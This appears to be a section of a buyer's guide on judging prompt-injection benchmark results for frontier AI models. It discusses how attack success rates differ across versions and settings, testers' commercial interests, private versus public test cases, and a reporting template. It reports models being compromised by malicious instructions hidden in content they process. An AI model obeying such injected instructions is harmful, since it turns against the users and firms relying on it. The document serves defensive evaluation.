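FrontierBreach shows that attack success rates can differ widely between versions of a model. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 in 91.4% of cases and against Grok 4.7 in 33.3%. But the rate rose from 31.4% for Kimi K3 to 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a buyer can't assume that a newer version is at least as secure as the one tested.

A model's settings can matter as much as its version. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that none of the public benchmarks or model cards Conley and Chang reviewed mentioned differences like the one reasoning made to Grok 4.1 Fast. FrontierBreach ran all its models at medium effort, so its results may not hold for a firm that uses a lower-effort setting.

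Providers can also update a model without changing its name. The building firm can check for this by rerunning the same small set of scenarios every month. If no attack succeeded in 30 independent scenarios before an update and the true success rate then rises to 10%, the chance that at least one attack succeeds in the next run is 96%. If the rate rises only to 2%, the chance is 45%, so a small set reliably detects only large changes.

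### Testers with something to sell

A company that sells defences gains when models look vulnerable, and a developer gains when its own model looks safe. A company that sells evaluations to developers also has a reason to keep its customers happy. These incentives can influence which attacks the testers choose and which results they publish, though they don't in themselves make a result wrong.

Cisco's study of 15 closed models concluded that protection has to move outside the model, to measures such as guardrails and monitoring, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, since attacks succeeded against every model. But the study left out products' filters, so a buyer would need a separate test to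 learn how much those filters help.

Gray Swan sells evaluations that developers can cite in their model cards, and it also sells Cygnal, a filter that blocks attacks on agents. According to Faisal, the company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and follows a written conflict-of-interest policy.

Gray Swan and Nvidia developed 12 safety benchmarks together, yet Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection, which is some evidence that Gray Swan doesn't favour its partners. But a day after the launch, the tracker's changelog listed injection results for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". The name suggests that Gray Swan modified this version itself. If so, Gray Swan is grading its own product, and a poor score for the original model makes the modified one look better. A buyer should ask whether Gray Swan trained that version on attacks from the same collection as the benchmark.

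### The case for private cases and in-house tests

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark cases private so that they stay out of training data. Keeping them private also avoids giving working attacks to criminals. These are good reasons, and a public benchmark that every developer has trained on may be of little use.

Keeping a benchmark private prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the user needs, and that Agent Security Bench counts harmless actions as successful attacks. They could find these problems only because both benchmarks are public. Private test cases also don't stay completely private when a tester runs a closed model through its developer's service, because the developer receives them.

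Testers can make an evaluation with private test cases easier to check by letting an independent reviewer inspect the cases under a confidentiality agreement. They can also publish old cases when they replace them, along with a random sample of the current ones. The sample has to be random because testers could otherwise choose the easiest cases, and readers would learn little about a hard test from those.

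A similar argument supports letting developers test their own models. They can test a model before release, switch its safeguards on and off, and inspect its internal reasoning, which outsiders often can't do. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes a process in which internal teams assess risks and third parties can confirm the findings, supply missing expertise and add independence. The forum's members have an interest in keeping the main role for themselves, but they are right that they have access outsiders often lack.

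The main objection to a developer's own evaluation is that the developer decides which results to publish. It could run ten tests and report the best three without stating anything false. Registering the list of tests in advance would prevent this, as would giving an outside tester enough access to repeat a few of them. Buyers can best use a developer's figure to compare the product with and without its safeguards. An outside test run the same way on every company's model is usually better for comparing rival products.

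### A reporting template

The template below covers everything a buyer needs to know about one result. The right-hand column applies it to the tracker's figure for Gemini 4 Argon, using the tracker's front page and news reports of the launch. "Missing" means those sources don't give the information, and the tracker's methodology page is the next place to look.

| Entry | What to report | Gemini 4 Argon on the Frontier Hazard Tracker |
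|---|---|---|
| Result | The rate and the unit it counts | 2.3%, the chance of compromise within 15 attacks. How the scenarios are averaged: missing |
| Tester and date | Who ran the test, and when | Gray Swan, published 1 December 2026. Date of the runs: missing |
| Model | Exact version and settings | Gemini 4 Argon. Version number and reasoning setting: missing |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards | Missing |
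| Scenarios | Number, user tasks and entry points | Malicious instructions hidden in content the model processes. Number and tasks: missing |
| Attacker | Position, knowledge and ability to revise attacks | An outsider who plants content. Knowledge and revisions: missing |
| Attacks | Source and rule for selection | Public competitions. Selection rule: missing |
| Budget | Attempts, turns, money or time | 15 attacks, all different according to UA.News |
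| Success | Condition, judge and judge's error rates | Missing |
| Utility | Legitimate tasks completed, with and without attacks | Missing |
| Uncertainty | Number of independent scenarios and interval | Missing |
| Access to cases | Public, private or open to reviewers | Private. Access for reviewers: missing |
| Validity checks | Contamination and test recognition | Private cases limit contamination. Check for test recognition: missing |
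| Interests | Who paid, and what the tester sells | Gray Swan says it paid. It sells evaluations to developers and a filter against attacks |
| Suitable use | The decision the result can support | Choosing which models to test further, but not estimating thefts a year |
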